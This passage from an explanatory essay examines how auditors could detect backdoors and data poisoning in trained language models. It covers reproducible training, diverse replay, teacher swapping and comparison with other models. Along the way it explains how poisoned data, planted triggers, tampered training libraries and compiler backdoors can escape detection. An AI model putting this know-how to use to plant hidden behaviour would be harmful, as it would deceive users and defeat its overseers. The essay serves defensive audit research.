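Suppose an attack takes 500 documents of 1,000 tokens each. One token in 12,000 would be poisoned in the smallest dataset, and one in 520,000 in the largest. The attacker would do the same work in both cases, but an auditor would have over 40 times as much to read in the largest. At 250 words a minute, a person would need about 1,500 years without a break to read its 260 billion tokens.

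The largest model in the experiment was small by current standards, so the result for the biggest models is an extrapolation. If the trend held, an attacker's share of the data would keep shrinking as the data grew.

An attacker who can only contribute data faces a limit that a dishonest trainer does not. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers an attacker whose secret rule for recognising triggers reaches the model only through the labels on training examples. The model must learn the rule from those examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples could run the same training and learn it too. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the attacker cannot plant it this way.

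Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using two rules that each depended on a secret key. With the easy rule, the attacker's and the defender's success rose together. With the rule designed to be unlearnable, neither did better than chance. The result does not cover tampered random numbers or weights that an attacker edits directly, and it does not help anyone find a backdoor. It assumes the defender already has representative examples of the trigger, perhaps from an investigation after an attack.

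### Why data is not readable source

Zingg and colleagues at ETH Zurich describe four differences between open-source software and models whose developers publish everything:

| | Open-source software | Fully published model |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing it | Anyone can rebuild many programs and compare the bits | Retraining is expensive and unlikely to give the same weights |
| Repairing it | Most fixes change a few lines, and update systems distribute them | Quick fixes are unreliable, and only retraining is sure to remove a flaw |
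| Who suffers from a flaw | Mostly whoever runs the software, so users want the fix | Sometimes strangers, for example if a criminal uses the model to plan an attack, and the criminal won't install a fix |
| Understanding it | People write code to be readable, and tools can help check it | Neither the weights nor the data show clearly what the model will do |

The main obstacle to treating training data as source code is the lack of a clear link between data and behaviour. A reviewer can work out what a suspicious line in `login` does, but a suspicious document in a training set might have no effect, or might matter only together with a few hundred others. Attackers can also disguise poisoned content. Zingg and colleagues cite research in which it never appeared word for word in the training data, or appeared only in encrypted form. An attacker may even be able to poison a model by changing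 the order of its training data, which would leave no bad document to find.

Finding a planted document may not reveal who planted it. A developer could plant one and blame whoever runs the website it came from. Zingg and colleagues therefore doubt that publishing the data does much to deter dishonest developers.

Low interpretability also hinders attackers, who can't be sure in advance what effect their poisoned documents will have. Comparing models with software slightly overstates how well inspection works for software. Reviewers can read source code, but bugs may go unnoticed in it for years, and the malicious code in XZ Utils was in release archives that anyone could have opened.

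### What published data still makes possible

A dataset too large for anyone to read in full can still be searched. Cesarano and Monperrus report that in late 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory found 1,008 instances of child sexual abuse material, about one in five million samples, in LAION-5B, a public dataset of five billion samples used to train image generators. The investigators could do this because the dataset was public and they knew what kind of material they were looking for. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't search for it this way, but if someone later notices that a model misbehaves whenever a certain phrase appears, anyone can search the published data for that phrase.

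Published data can also be compared. If two groups have copies of the same collection of web pages and one copy contains extra documents, people can read just those documents, which are far fewer than the whole collection. Comparison also helps assign blame, because a poisoned page in everybody's copy probably came from the web, while one that appears only in the developer's copy needs an explanation.

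Both uses depend on a copy that the developer cannot secretly change. Cesarano and Monperrus describe tools such as DVC and lakeFS, which save fixed snapshots of a dataset so that a training run can refer to an exact version. If the developer publishes a hash of the snapshot before training and other people keep copies, any later change will be detectable. An attacker then has to worry about detection methods invented later as well as those that exist at the time of the attack.

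Developers often publish less than this. Zingg and colleagues note that some release lists of web addresses instead of the documents, and the pages at those addresses can change or disappear. Others publish most of their data but withhold what they have no right to share. Lawsuits over copyright and personal information give developers a reason to publish less.

Even publishing a complete, fixed dataset would not prove that the developer trained on it. The most direct evidence would be a second training run on the same data that gives the same result.

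## Can a training run be repeated bit for bit?

A second training run can expose tampering only if two honest runs give the same weights. Cesarano and Monperrus call training inherently non-reproducible and say the weights differ even when the same procedure runs on the same machines. That is true under default settings, but the causes they name, such as rounding in a changing order, all have remedies, and by 2026 several groups had repeated training steps exactly. One company released a model of 1.61 billion weights with tools that, it says, let anyone repeat any training step on a different kind of chip.

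### What a seed fixes

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) draws on a distinction between randomness in the software and variation in the hardware. A seed can fix only the software randomness, which includes the starting weights, the order of the data and sometimes dropout. Dropout switches off a random part of the model at each step to keep the model from depending on any one part. The random numbers come from a generator, a formula that turns a seed into a long list of random-looking numbers. Running the same generator in the same way with the same seed produces the same list.

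The choice of seed can change a model's results a good deal. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Bit-Identical Medical Deep Learning via Structured Orthogonal Initialization*, trained a model to recognise heart rhythms with 20 different seeds. Its score on one rare group of rhythms ranged from 0.766 to 0.969, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That group had only 14 test cases, which exaggerates the swings. The average over all rhythms varied by only 4.1 points.

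Shkolnikov then trained a model without a random seed, computing the starting weights from a formula, ordering the data by a fixed rule and replacing chip operations whose results vary from run to run. Repeated runs on the same hardware produced weights with the same hash. The model was small, with 1.83 million weights.

A declared seed would have worked as well for an auditor as no seed. The chip operations are harder to repeat because their results vary even when the seed is fixed.

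### Why the order of addition matters

A computer stores each number in a fixed number of bits, so it has to round most results. The 16-bit format FP16 goes up to 65,504, and near that limit the numbers it can store are 32 apart. Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026), in *Hawkeye*, add 65504, −65504 and 1 in two ways:

```
(65504 + −65504) + 1   =   0 + 1            =   1
65504 + (−65504 + 1)   =   65504 + −65504   =   0
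```

In the second line, −65504 + 1 should be −65503. FP16 can't represent that number, so the computer rounds it to −65504 and the 1 is lost. Every addition here follows the floating-point standard exactly, and the totals differ only because the numbers are added in a different order.

A training step adds corrections from as many as millions of tokens, and the chip divides each long sum among many small processors. In the fastest method, each processor adds its part to a shared total as soon as it finishes. The order in which they finish varies from run to run, which changes the last digits of the total. The next step starts from slightly different weights, and after thousands of steps, two runs with the same seed have produced different models.

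The remedy is to make the processors add in a fixed order, but this can be slow because they have to wait for each other. In *DASH*, Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that a fixed order slowed the calculation of corrections by up to 37.9% in a widely used version of attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to others. They rearranged the work so that fewer processors waited at any moment, which made the fixed-order calculation up to 1.28 times as fast as before.

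Additions can also run in parallel in a fixed order. Adding eight numbers one after another takes seven rounds, while adding them in pairs, and then adding the sums in pairs, takes three, and the pairing can be the same every time. In *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) built this order into Triton, a compiler for programs that run on graphics chips. On two Nvidia chips, 19 of the 27 programs they tested came within 10% of their speed without a fixed order, and five were faster.

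### Repeating a run on the same machines

Software is deterministic if the same machine and software give the same result every time. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, describes its training software this way in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its engineers traced most of the variation to the stage of each step that calculates corrections, and they changed three things:

- In attention, the processors used to add to one shared total. Now each has its own total, and a later operation adds the totals in a fixed order.
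- Some layers send each token to only a few specialised parts of the model, and data from several chips competed for places in the same area of memory. The engineers gave each chip's data a separate area and settled the order of the tokens beforehand.
- One small matrix multiplication split its sums into pieces and combined them in no fixed order. It now writes out the pieces separately and adds them in order.

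DeepSeek wanted this mainly for its own engineers. If the model's error suddenly jumps during training, they can repeat the steps, get the same jump and look for the cause. The report says the changes reduce speed only slightly but gives no overall figure for the slowdown. Its section on determinism does not claim that a different kind of chip would give the same bits, or that outsiders could repeat the training.

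Other groups have tested exact repetition on a smaller scale. Hatta reports that Chen and colleagues reproduced six open-source models and one commercial model exactly, by recording one run's random choices, reusing them in the next, and replacing operations whose results varied. *ReplayAudit* (2026) replayed 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models of 7 to 14 billion weights, and every step gave identical bits. The models' accuracy in predicting the next token stayed within 0.011 percentage points of that from ordinary training. Each replayed run lasted 300 steps, whereas training a model from scratch can take a million.

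This refutes the claim that two runs on the same machines must differ. Hatta also cites the Software Engineering Institute, an American research centre, which calls the irreproducibility of machine learning a "myth". That is too strong, because the guarantees come with conditions. According to Yang and colleagues, the deterministic mode of PyTorch, the most common machine-learning framework, covers only one release on one platform. Intel guarantees identical results from its mathematics library only if the program, the type of processor instructions and the number of parallel threads stay the same. Even updating a chip's driver can change the bits, because the driver sometimes does the last part of the translation into machine code.

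### The same bits on different machines

An auditor who had to satisfy all those conditions would need a copy of the developer's cluster. Bitwise reproducibility is more useful to her than determinism, because it means that different machines, including different kinds of chip, produce exactly the same bits. Two chips can each be deterministic and still produce different results from each other.

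Badash and colleagues give an example in which a chip has to calculate 65504 + 0.001 − 65504 + 0.001. Nvidia's A100 chip gives 0.0020, and its L40S gives 0. A chip that adds the two large numbers first keeps the small ones, while a chip that first adds each small number to a large one loses both to rounding. (Their example is a little puzzling, because they also found that the L40S's generation of chips adds in the same pattern as the A100's.)

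Results can also differ between chips for reasons other than order. Many chips can calculate a × b + c in one operation, called a fused multiply-add, which rounds once instead of twice. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. The exact product is 1.5129. Rounding it to 1.51 before subtracting gives 0, while the fused operation gives 0.0029. Compilers insert the fused operation automatically, and in different places for different chips.

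Subnormal numbers cause similar trouble. These are values so close to zero that the computer stores them with fewer digits than usual, and calculating with them is slow. Apple's graphics chips replace them with zero, while Nvidia's chips and ordinary processors keep them unless a programmer chooses otherwise.

### How Gensyn trained Open-1B

In September 2026 the company Gensyn released Open-1B, a language model that it had trained to be bitwise reproducible on Nvidia chips, Apple chips and ordinary processors. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *Open-1B*, describe the method. All the calculations go through a library called RepOps, which settles each source of disagreement in advance:

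| Source of disagreement | What RepOps does |
|---|---|
| Chips add long sums in different orders | Uses one order everywhere |
| Some chips fuse a multiplication and an addition | Never fuses them |
| Some chips replace subnormal numbers with zero | Replaces them on every chip |
| Generators on different chips turn one seed into different numbers | Uses one generator everywhere |
| Nvidia's software replaces division by a multiplication that rounds differently | Uses the multiplication everywhere |

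The library limits every chip to what the least capable one can do. For example, Apple's chips can't be relied on to keep subnormal numbers, so the library has to discard them on the other chips too.

RepOps calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the list, so the thousandth number is the same whichever chip computes it and whatever else that chip has computed. An ordinary generator would not work, because each number depends on the ones before it and the result changes if the chip divides the work differently.

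The data must also arrive in the same order. Ordinary software divides the data among the chips first, so a cluster of 48 chips processes it in a different order from a cluster of eight. Gensyn instead defined one long stream of text, cut into pieces of 4,097 tokens. The seed determines which source supplies the next document and the order of documents within each source. The software assigns the pieces to chips only after this order is set. Piece number 60 goes to chip 12 in a cluster of 48 and to chip 4 in a cluster of eight, but it belongs to the same training step in both.

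Finally, the chips have to combine their corrections. Nvidia's standard communication software picks an order that depends on the number of machines. Gensyn replaced it with a fixed pattern. Within each machine, the eight chips' corrections are added in order. With six machines, whose totals are g0 to g5, the next stage always calculates

((g0 + g1) + (g2 + g3)) + (g4 + g5)

which is a different sum, in its last digits, from adding the six totals one by one.

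All this lets a single device do the work of the cluster one piece at a time. For most of the training, each step contained 288 small batches of 16,384 tokens, six for each of the 48 chips. To replay a step, a device does the following:

1. It loads the weights and the optimizer state (the running averages that help to set the size of each correction).
2. It works out from the seed which text each chip received.
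3. It calculates the corrections for all 288 batches, one after another.
4. It adds them in the same pattern as the cluster and applies them to the weights.
5. It hashes the result and compares the hash with the one that Gensyn published for that step.

Gensyn published the dataset, the training code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. An auditor can check the step right after a checkpoint by starting from the published weights. To check any other step, she would first have to rebuild the weights by replaying the steps since the last checkpoint.

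At the speed Gensyn measured on the Nvidia H100 it used for training, one chip would take about 15 minutes for a single step, about a day for a hundred steps, and more than two years for the whole run of 80,957 steps. Gensyn therefore expects many auditors to share the work.

### What the run shows, and what it cost

The evidence that the method works comes from Gensyn. Technical problems interrupted the training, so the company completed it in seven segments. Each time it restarted from a checkpoint, it repeated some steps and checked that the hashes matched the earlier ones. These checks test determinism on the original cluster. Donaghy and colleagues describe the replay tool for other devices, but do not say how many steps they replayed with it and report no results from outside auditors.

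They also write that the run ends in a single hash that "definitively proves" the model's origin. As with software packages, the hash doesn't prove this until somebody repeats the work. An auditor who uses RepOps to repeat the run must also trust that library, which Gensyn calls proprietary.

The price in speed was high. Gensyn trained the same design in ordinary PyTorch for comparison, on machines with eight H100 chips each:

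| Machines | Tokens per second, PyTorch | Tokens per second, Open-1B | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 288,000 | 42,100 | 6.8 times |
| 2 | 534,000 | 82,700 | 6.5 times |
| 4 | 923,000 | 159,700 | 5.8 times |
| 6 | 1,136,000 | 217,500 | 5.2 times |

These figures leave out the hashing, which took about six seconds per step. With hashing, six machines processed 169,400 tokens per second, so the real run was 6.7 times slower than PyTorch. It took 27.8 days of computing, while PyTorch would have needed about four. The gap narrows on larger clusters partly because PyTorch lost efficiency on Gensyn's slow network, so it might narrow less on a faster one.

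Even these speeds required some loss of accuracy. Models usually train in a 16-bit format, but the reproducible version of that format was 12.2 times slower than PyTorch on one machine, so Gensyn did most of the model's calculations with 8-bit integers. Chips process these quickly, and adding integers involves no rounding, so the order of addition doesn't affect the result. But 8-bit integers represent values less precisely. After 400 billion tokens, Open-1B's training loss (the measure of its error) was about 0.2 higher than that of the PyTorch version, which means it typically gave the correct next token about 18% less probability.

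The slowdown also limited how much text Gensyn could train on. OLMo 2 1B, an open model of similar size from another developer, had trained on 4 trillion tokens, ten times as many as Open-1B. OLMo 2 1B averaged 61.5 on ten standard tests, while Open-1B averaged 50.1. Most of that difference probably comes from the amount of text, though the integer arithmetic may also have contributed.

Reproducibility also limits the methods that developers can use. In Gensyn's early attempts, training with 8-bit integers became unstable after about 2,000 steps. The standard fix is to round numbers up or down at random, but then a run can be replayed exactly only if the random choices are reproducible too. Gensyn instead recalculated the spacing between the integer levels from the current weights at every step, which added about 2% to the training time.

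### Reproducing a chip's arithmetic afterwards

Gensyn accepted slower training so that other devices could repeat it. Hawkeye, the system that Badash and colleagues built, instead imitates the training chip on an ordinary processor, so the training itself does not change. The auditor needs to know only which chip the trainer used. Nvidia does not fully document how its chips round and add inside a matrix multiplication, so the researchers worked out the details by experiment.

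One of their tests finds which numbers the chip adds together first. The chip's basic operation adds 16 products to a running total, so it sums 17 numbers. The researchers pick a group of these, fill it with very large values that cancel out, and make all the others very small. Then they run the operation again with the group set to zero. If the chip sums the group on its own first, the large values cancel before any small value is added to them, and the two results match. If a small value is added to a large one before the group cancels, rounding removes it, as it removed the 1 in the FP16 example, and the results differ. Repeating this for every possible group reveals the whole order of addition.

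The researchers used further tests to find how the chip rounds, how many digits it keeps in intermediate results and how it handles subnormal numbers. They built these findings into a simulator and compared it with three generations of Nvidia chips in three number formats. The simulator matched the chips bit for bit in every case, including matrices with 4,096 rows and columns.

Hawkeye covers matrix multiplication, which is most of the work in training. An auditor would also have to reproduce the other operations, the way the software divided large matrices into small ones, and the communication between chips. Yang and colleagues have done part of this. They worked out, again by experiment, the order of addition in Nvidia's closed matrix library and wrote their own version, which matches it bit for bit on three recent chips, apart from a bug they found in the original. Nobody has yet combined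 such pieces to replay a whole training step from an ordinary run. An ordinary processor is also much slower at this arithmetic than the chip it imitates, so the method shifts much of the computing burden from the trainer to the auditor.

### Stages that are harder to repeat

Open-1B covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a fixed collection of text. Developers of current models usually follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training code adjusts the weights to favour those that scored higher. The run generates this training data as it goes, so an auditor has to repeat the model's attempts as well as the training on them.

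Small numerical errors can change the text a model generates. If two possible next tokens are almost equally likely, a change in the last digit can decide between them, and everything after that token may be different. Batching can introduce such errors, because chips process many prompts together and the size of the batch can affect the order of addition. Yang and colleagues cite measurements on a 7-billion-weight model in which changing the batch size, the number of chips or the chip generation altered accuracy by up to nine percentage points and the length of some answers by thousands of tokens.

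Engineers have made progress toward bit-for-bit repeatability. DeepSeek built its software so that a token's result does not depend on its place in the batch. *Detent* (2026) lists four other systems that produce identical bits when the model writes an answer and when the training software processes that answer. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) finds that ordinary software on Nvidia chips is already deterministic in nearly all cases. It also finds that batch size can affect the result, but the content of the other prompts does not. An auditor might therefore need a record of only the batch sizes, not the other prompts.

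*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) is more cautious. It lists things to record for an exact replay, including the software and driver versions, the arrangement of the chips, the order of the requests and which requests were batched together. It calls these "necessary controls" but does not say they are sufficient.

A model that learns to search the web or query a live service during training receives replies that may be impossible to obtain again. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that outside sources can change their content without notice or a new version number. The developer can save every reply for an auditor to use when repeating the run. The auditor could then confirm that the weights follow from those replies, but not that the replies came from the original sources. An attacker who changed the saved replies before training would escape notice unless someone else had kept a copy.

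Many models learn partly from human labels, such as judgements about which of two answers is better. These labels depend on the instructions, who the people were and how the developer settled disagreements, and the same people might answer differently next time, so nobody can recompute them. They have to be included in the recipe as data, which auditors either accept or check by asking other people.

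Scale is the remaining difficulty. Gensyn used 48 chips, while the largest developers use many thousands. Gensyn's fixed pattern for combining corrections took 1.13 times as long as Nvidia's standard method on two machines, 1.59 times on four and 3.54 times on six. The method works in pairs, which suits six machines poorly, so the slowdown may grow less steeply than these figures suggest, but there are no measurements for larger clusters. A model many times larger than Open-1B would also not fit on one ordinary device, so its auditors would need something closer to a cluster.

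### Physics, cost and choice

Physical limits explain very little of the difficulty in repeating a training run bit for bit. Limited storage makes rounding unavoidable, but rounding follows exact rules, and the same operations in the same order always give the same bits. Timing inside a chip varies, but software can be written so that timing does not affect the result. Nobody can repeat events outside the calculation, such as a live website's reply, a person's judgement or a temporary hardware fault. However, a developer can record the replies and judgements, and replaying the run can expose the fault.

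Cost is a bigger obstacle. Determinism on one set of machines has become cheap enough that, according to Qiang and colleagues, companies increasingly treat it as standard practice. Getting identical bits on any kind of chip still involved a five- to sevenfold overhead for Gensyn and produced a weaker model. The overhead will probably fall somewhat, since the company calculated its hashes on slow ordinary processors and plans to move them onto the training chips. But a developer who spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a run would find even a doubling of the cost hard to accept, and auditors would also have to pay for the replay.

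The remaining obstacles come from choices that chip makers and developers make. Chip makers don't publish the exact order in which their chips do arithmetic, and developers choose fast settings over repeatable ones. Developers also decide what to release. Donaghy and colleagues class DeepSeek's models as "open weight", which means that users get the weights but only a partial account of the data and methods. DeepSeek's own engineers can apparently repeat their training steps, but an outsider without the data could not repeat one even on identical chips.

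## Is there a version of double-compiling for trained weights?

An auditor who repeats a training run with the developer's own software also repeats anything malicious that the software does. Compilers have the same problem, and David Wheeler's diverse double-compiling (DDC) deals with it by bringing in a second, unrelated compiler. Let S be a compiler's published source and A the suspect binary, which its makers say they built by having the compiler compile S. The test goes like this:

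```
X = unrelated compiler applied to S
Y = X applied to S
compare Y with A, bit for bit
```

X and A contain different machine code because different compilers produced them. But S specifies how both should behave, so they should produce the same file when they compile S. If A contains Thompson's backdoor and the unrelated compiler does not, Y will not contain it and will differ from A.

### What the test relies on

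Suppose S is a training recipe and A is a file of weights. Most of what makes the test work is then missing or harder to get:

| What DDC relies on | For a compiler | For trained weights |
|---|---|---|
| The recipe fixes behaviour | The source determines the right output for every program | The recipe leaves much of the behaviour open unless it also fixes the seed and every rounding |
| The tested object can rebuild itself | The compiler compiles its own source | Weights cannot turn a recipe into weights |
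| An unrelated tool can do the same job | Different groups have written C compilers | Different chips exist, but their results differ in the last digits |
| The checker's equipment is honest | Computer, operating system, comparison program | All of these, plus chips, drivers and training libraries |

The missing self-rebuild matters because the second compilation removes the unrelated compiler's effects on the machine code. If that compiler generates slow, clumsy code, X will be slow and clumsy too, but Y will not be, because X generates code as S specifies. Training has no such second step, so if the auditor's chips add numbers in a different order, the effect stays in the weights and she cannot remove it. Even a model that writes its successor's training script does not rebuild itself in this sense, since the successor is meant to be different.

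For weights, then, the match has to come at the first step, and ordinary training does not provide one.

### How far honest runs disagree

A model with two weights shows why a recipe can leave behaviour open. It multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight and adds the results. Every training example has the inputs (1, 1) and the right answer 2, so any two weights that add up to 2 fit the data perfectly. With a step size of 0.25, one correction is enough:

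| Starting weights | Final weights | Answer to (1, 1) | Answer to (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1.5, 0.5) | 2 | 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | (0.5, 1.5) | 2 | 0.5 |

Nobody tampered with either run, and testing on inputs like the training data cannot distinguish the models. They differ on an input that the data never covered, which is also where an attacker would put a trigger.

Models with similar test scores can still disagree a lot. Two models that each answer 90% of questions correctly may disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of them. Shkolnikov's heart-rhythm models, for example, varied much more in their scores on the rarest group of rhythms than in their average scores.

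Even deliberately planted behaviour varies between runs. Sumit and colleagues used the same procedure to plant the same backdoor in three copies of a Llama model, varying only random choices such as which 200 examples carried the trigger and in what order the model saw them. All three refused practically every request that ended with the trigger. But one also refused after about 91% of the incorrect triggers the researchers tried, and another after only about 39%. Someone comparing these two on odd-looking inputs would conclude that they had different backdoors.

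Rounding differences alone may change a trained model as much as a new random seed does. Afzaal, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Optimization and Reproducibility in Deep Learning Model Training*, cite work by Hong and colleagues, who found that changing the hardware or compiler varied a model's output about as much as changing the starting conditions. If this holds for large models, an auditor who trains on an unrelated toolchain without controlling the arithmetic gets, in effect, a different model.

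Researchers often accept this and use a looser standard. According to Afzaal and colleagues, they usually call a model reproducible if the same setup gives comparable results, which in practice means that the scores from several runs overlap. This standard is reasonable for science but not for security, because a good backdoor doesn't change scores on ordinary tests.

### Replaying the run on unrelated machines

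The closest substitute for DDC is to specify the arithmetic in the training recipe. If the recipe fixes the data, the code, the seed, the order of every sum and the rounding rules, only one file of weights is correct. Two unrelated toolchains that follow the recipe should each produce that file in a single step. To go unnoticed, an attacker would then have to corrupt both toolchains so that they make identical errors.

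This diverse replay would catch the malicious training extension (A)iSpy, a tampered driver or matrix library, and a backdoor in one chip maker's hardware. It would not catch poisoned data, a malicious training script or a specially chosen seed, because both runs use them.

A training replay cannot catch the ImpNet backdoor, because a machine-learning compiler adds it to the finished model. Comparing the machine code of two compiled versions doesn't help either, since different compilers write different code and a compiled model cannot perform the second step of double-compiling, which would remove the difference. An auditor can instead compare the two versions' answers. Gensyn offers a version of this idea in its Reproducible Execution Environment (REE), a toolchain that compiles and runs finished models with bit-identical results on different hardware. Each run produces a receipt with hashes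 of the model version, the prompt, the settings and the answer.

REE has two commands for checking a receipt. The `validate` command recomputes the hashes from the receipt's own contents, so an attacker's receipt would pass. The `verify` command runs the model again. If an infected compiler had produced a suspicious answer, rerunning the model on a clean toolchain would give a different answer, so a victim could expose the backdoor afterwards without learning the trigger. The check covers one answer at a time, and somebody has to be suspicious enough to run it.

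A mismatch in a diverse replay, like one in DDC, does not prove an attack, since a bug or a faulty chip could also cause it. But because every operation has one right result, the auditor can look for the first operation on which the toolchains disagree and check that one by itself. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for settling such disputes between computer operators, along with RepOps, a library that makes operations reproducible so that a disagreement means someone's result is wrong. Where an operation can have more than one acceptable result, Badash and colleagues warn that a malicious operator might use the variation to make harmful changes that nobody notices.

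A diverse replay proves more when the toolchains are less related. An auditor of Open-1B can use different hardware, drivers and chip compilers from Gensyn's, but she still runs RepOps, the library used to train the model, on every machine.

Hawkeye, which Badash and colleagues wrote to imitate Nvidia's arithmetic on an ordinary processor, is more independent. They have no part in the training software, and they publish Hawkeye's source code. The current version could not check Open-1B, because it covers only matrix multiplication in floating-point formats, and Gensyn mostly used 8-bit integers. Integer arithmetic is easier to imitate, however, because adding integers involves no rounding.

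### Swapping the teacher

When a suspect model has written training data or graded answers, a developer can hand that job to a model of unrelated lineage, train a second student, and compare it with the first. The suspect teacher takes the place of the suspect compiler. Swapping it closes some routes into the student and leaves others open:

| Route into the student | Does an unrelated teacher close it? |
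|---|---|
| The teacher's probabilities, including on-policy distillation | Yes, if the new teacher is clean |
| The teacher's answers to prompts that contain the trigger | Yes, because a clean teacher answers them normally |
| Traits hidden in harmless-looking output | Yes for the old teacher's traits, but the new teacher may bring its own |
| Poisoned prompts that come with their answers | No |
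| The student's starting weights | No |
| Poisoned web pages that both teachers learned from | No |
| The code that selects prompts and filters answers | No |

Poisoned pairs are a serious gap, because Sumit's Llama and Gemma students learned a backdoor from them without any teacher.

The comparison can also mislead an auditor about where a backdoor came from. In another part of the same study, Qwen students learned from 150 triggered prompts with a fixed refusal and 2,850 clean prompts. The students refused after the trigger 62% of the time when the infected teacher had written the clean answers, and about 10% of the time when people had written them. An auditor who saw the backdoor nearly vanish after removing the teacher would naturally conclude that it had come from the teacher, although the same 150 poisoned examples were in the data both times. Sumit and colleagues suggest that students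 find a related model's style easier to learn than human writing, which may leave them more capacity for the poisoned examples, but they have not tested this.

It is also hard to be sure that a teacher model is unrelated. Two C compilers by different groups share little code, but two language models may have trained on much of the same web text, including text that older models wrote. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* reports that hidden traits can pass even between models that do not share starting weights.

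DDC also works when the unrelated compiler is old, slow and missing many features, so long as it can compile S correctly. Those faults disappear in the second step, and users go on running the original binary. A teacher swap lacks this advantage, because a weaker teacher usually makes a weaker student. The developer can't use that student to clear the stronger one, since the two would differ even without a backdoor. Swapping the teacher therefore makes more sense as a way to remove a backdoor than as a test for one. If the developer keeps the new student and discards the old one, the suspect teacher's influence ends, whether or not anybody finds a backdoor.

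### Comparing with independently trained models

A buyer without the training recipe can still ask the suspect model and several models from other developers the same questions, and look for answers that only the suspect gives. This requires no cooperation or special arithmetic, but it works poorly against a backdoor with a rare trigger.

Suppose the trigger is a particular pair of neighbouring words from a 50,000-word vocabulary, and the auditor sends a million prompts of 100 random words each.

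1. There are 50,000 × 50,000 = 2.5 billion possible pairs. A prompt has 99 places where the pair could occur, so about one prompt in 25 million contains it.
2. The chance that any of the million prompts contains it is about 4%.
3. Suppose that every honest model gives an odd answer to one prompt in 100, each for its own reasons. The auditor compares the suspect with three other models and keeps the prompts on which those three agree and the suspect does not. That leaves about 9,700.
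4. In the unlikely case that the trigger came up, it is in one of those 9,700 prompts, and the other 9,699 are innocent.

Adding more reference models hardly shortens the list, because it consists of the suspect's own quirks. Sending more prompts helps if the trigger is two words long. Sending 75 million would give a 95% chance of including it, but would also produce about 730,000 innocent disagreements. A three-word trigger would take nearly four trillion prompts for the same chance. The trigger may also have to be in the right place. Sumit and colleagues cite an experiment by Raghuram and colleagues in which a phrase that a model had learned at the end of an instruction worked 99.2% of the time there, but 35.2% of the time at a random position. If the two-word trigger worked only at the end, the auditor's chance of hitting it with a million prompts would fall from 4% to 0.04%.

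An auditor would do better to test phrases that an attacker might plausibly choose than random words, because real prompts are not random words. But the attacker can anticipate those phrases and choose a different one.

Comparison is more useful for behaviour that needs no trigger, such as a constant bias towards one company's products. The auditor could ask a thousand shopping questions and count how often each model recommends that company. But she needs to know how much honest models vary, and a few reference models give a poor estimate of that. If she has n honest models and tests another of the same kind, its count will be the highest or lowest with probability 2/(n + 1). With three references, this would happen to an honest model half the time. She would need 39 to reduce that to 5%.

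Nobody trains 39 large models for an audit, and models from different companies are not of the same kind, because their makers chose different data and rules. Their training data also overlap, so if an attacker had poisoned a popular website, the suspect and the references might all misbehave in the same way, and the comparison would show nothing unusual.

### Who checks the checker?

Diverse replay is the only one of the three methods that gives an exact answer, and at present its best example depends on one company's library. Suppose someone with access to the source of RepOps had added two lines to the function that adds up the corrections:

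```
add(corrections):
    if this is the target run:
        push corrections towards the backdoor
    return sum in the fixed order
```

The training run would produce weights with a backdoor. An auditor who replayed a step on an Apple laptop would use the same library, which would detect the run and shift the corrections in the same way. Every auditor's hash would match the published one, whatever chips they used, because the altered function is reproducible and the hashes test only reproducibility.

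There is no sign that RepOps does this, but Thompson's `login` users had no sign of a backdoor either, and they could at least read their compiler's source code. *Reflections on Trusting Trust & AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, extends the worry to the defender's other tools, since an infected compiler could insert itself into the disassembler used to look for it.

Unlike Thompson's compiler, RepOps does not build its own next version, so this attack would not need a second block of code to copy itself. One replay with an independent library would expose it, so it matters whether anyone else can read, rebuild or rewrite RepOps.

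Gensyn's own publications answer the first two parts. Donaghy and colleagues describe RepOps as "a proprietary library". REE also contains RepOps, and Gensyn states that REE's scripts are open source but the toolchain as a whole is not. Users download the proprietary components from the company's servers under its licence. Outsiders therefore can't review all the source or rebuild the binaries to check that they match it.

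Rewriting RepOps looks possible but not easy. Gensyn's *Internals*, a page of its technical documentation, and the Open-1B paper together describe much of the design:

- Functions such as exp and tanh are "correctly rounded", meaning that they return the nearest number the format can store. Each input has only one such answer, so anybody's correct version would agree.
- Sums follow one fixed order, with blocks of a fixed size. Gensyn does not give the size on that page, and an independent programmer would need it.
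- The two descriptions conflict over a × b + c. Gensyn's page has RepOps add up values with fused operations, while Donaghy and colleagues say that it never fuses them. Perhaps one account covers a different version or only part of the library. A programmer who made the wrong choice would get mismatches from the first step.

The bits also change between releases. Version 0.6.0 of REE altered the results of one operation, and Gensyn warns that some older receipts may no longer pass `verify`. It recommends checking an old receipt with the version that produced it. This is sensible, but it makes an old binary on Gensyn's servers the standard for correctness, instead of a written rule.

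Languages such as C have published standards, so someone can write a compiler without seeing anyone else's. The floating-point standard doesn't set the order of additions in a long sum, so two training libraries can both follow it and still get different results. Microsoft also publishes an open-source library for reproducible deep learning on GitHub, but it would be a useful independent check on RepOps only if it followed the same conventions to the last bit.

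An independent programmer could still settle the open questions by experiment, as Badash and colleagues did for chips whose arithmetic Nvidia doesn't fully document. She could feed RepOps numbers chosen to reveal the order in which it adds and whether it fuses operations, then write a library that gives the same results. Her library would reproduce the ordinary behaviour she had observed but not a hidden exception for one particular training run, so an auditor could detect the exception as a mismatch between the two libraries. Gensyn could make the job much easier by publishing a full specification with test cases, without giving away its fast code.

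### The compilers underneath

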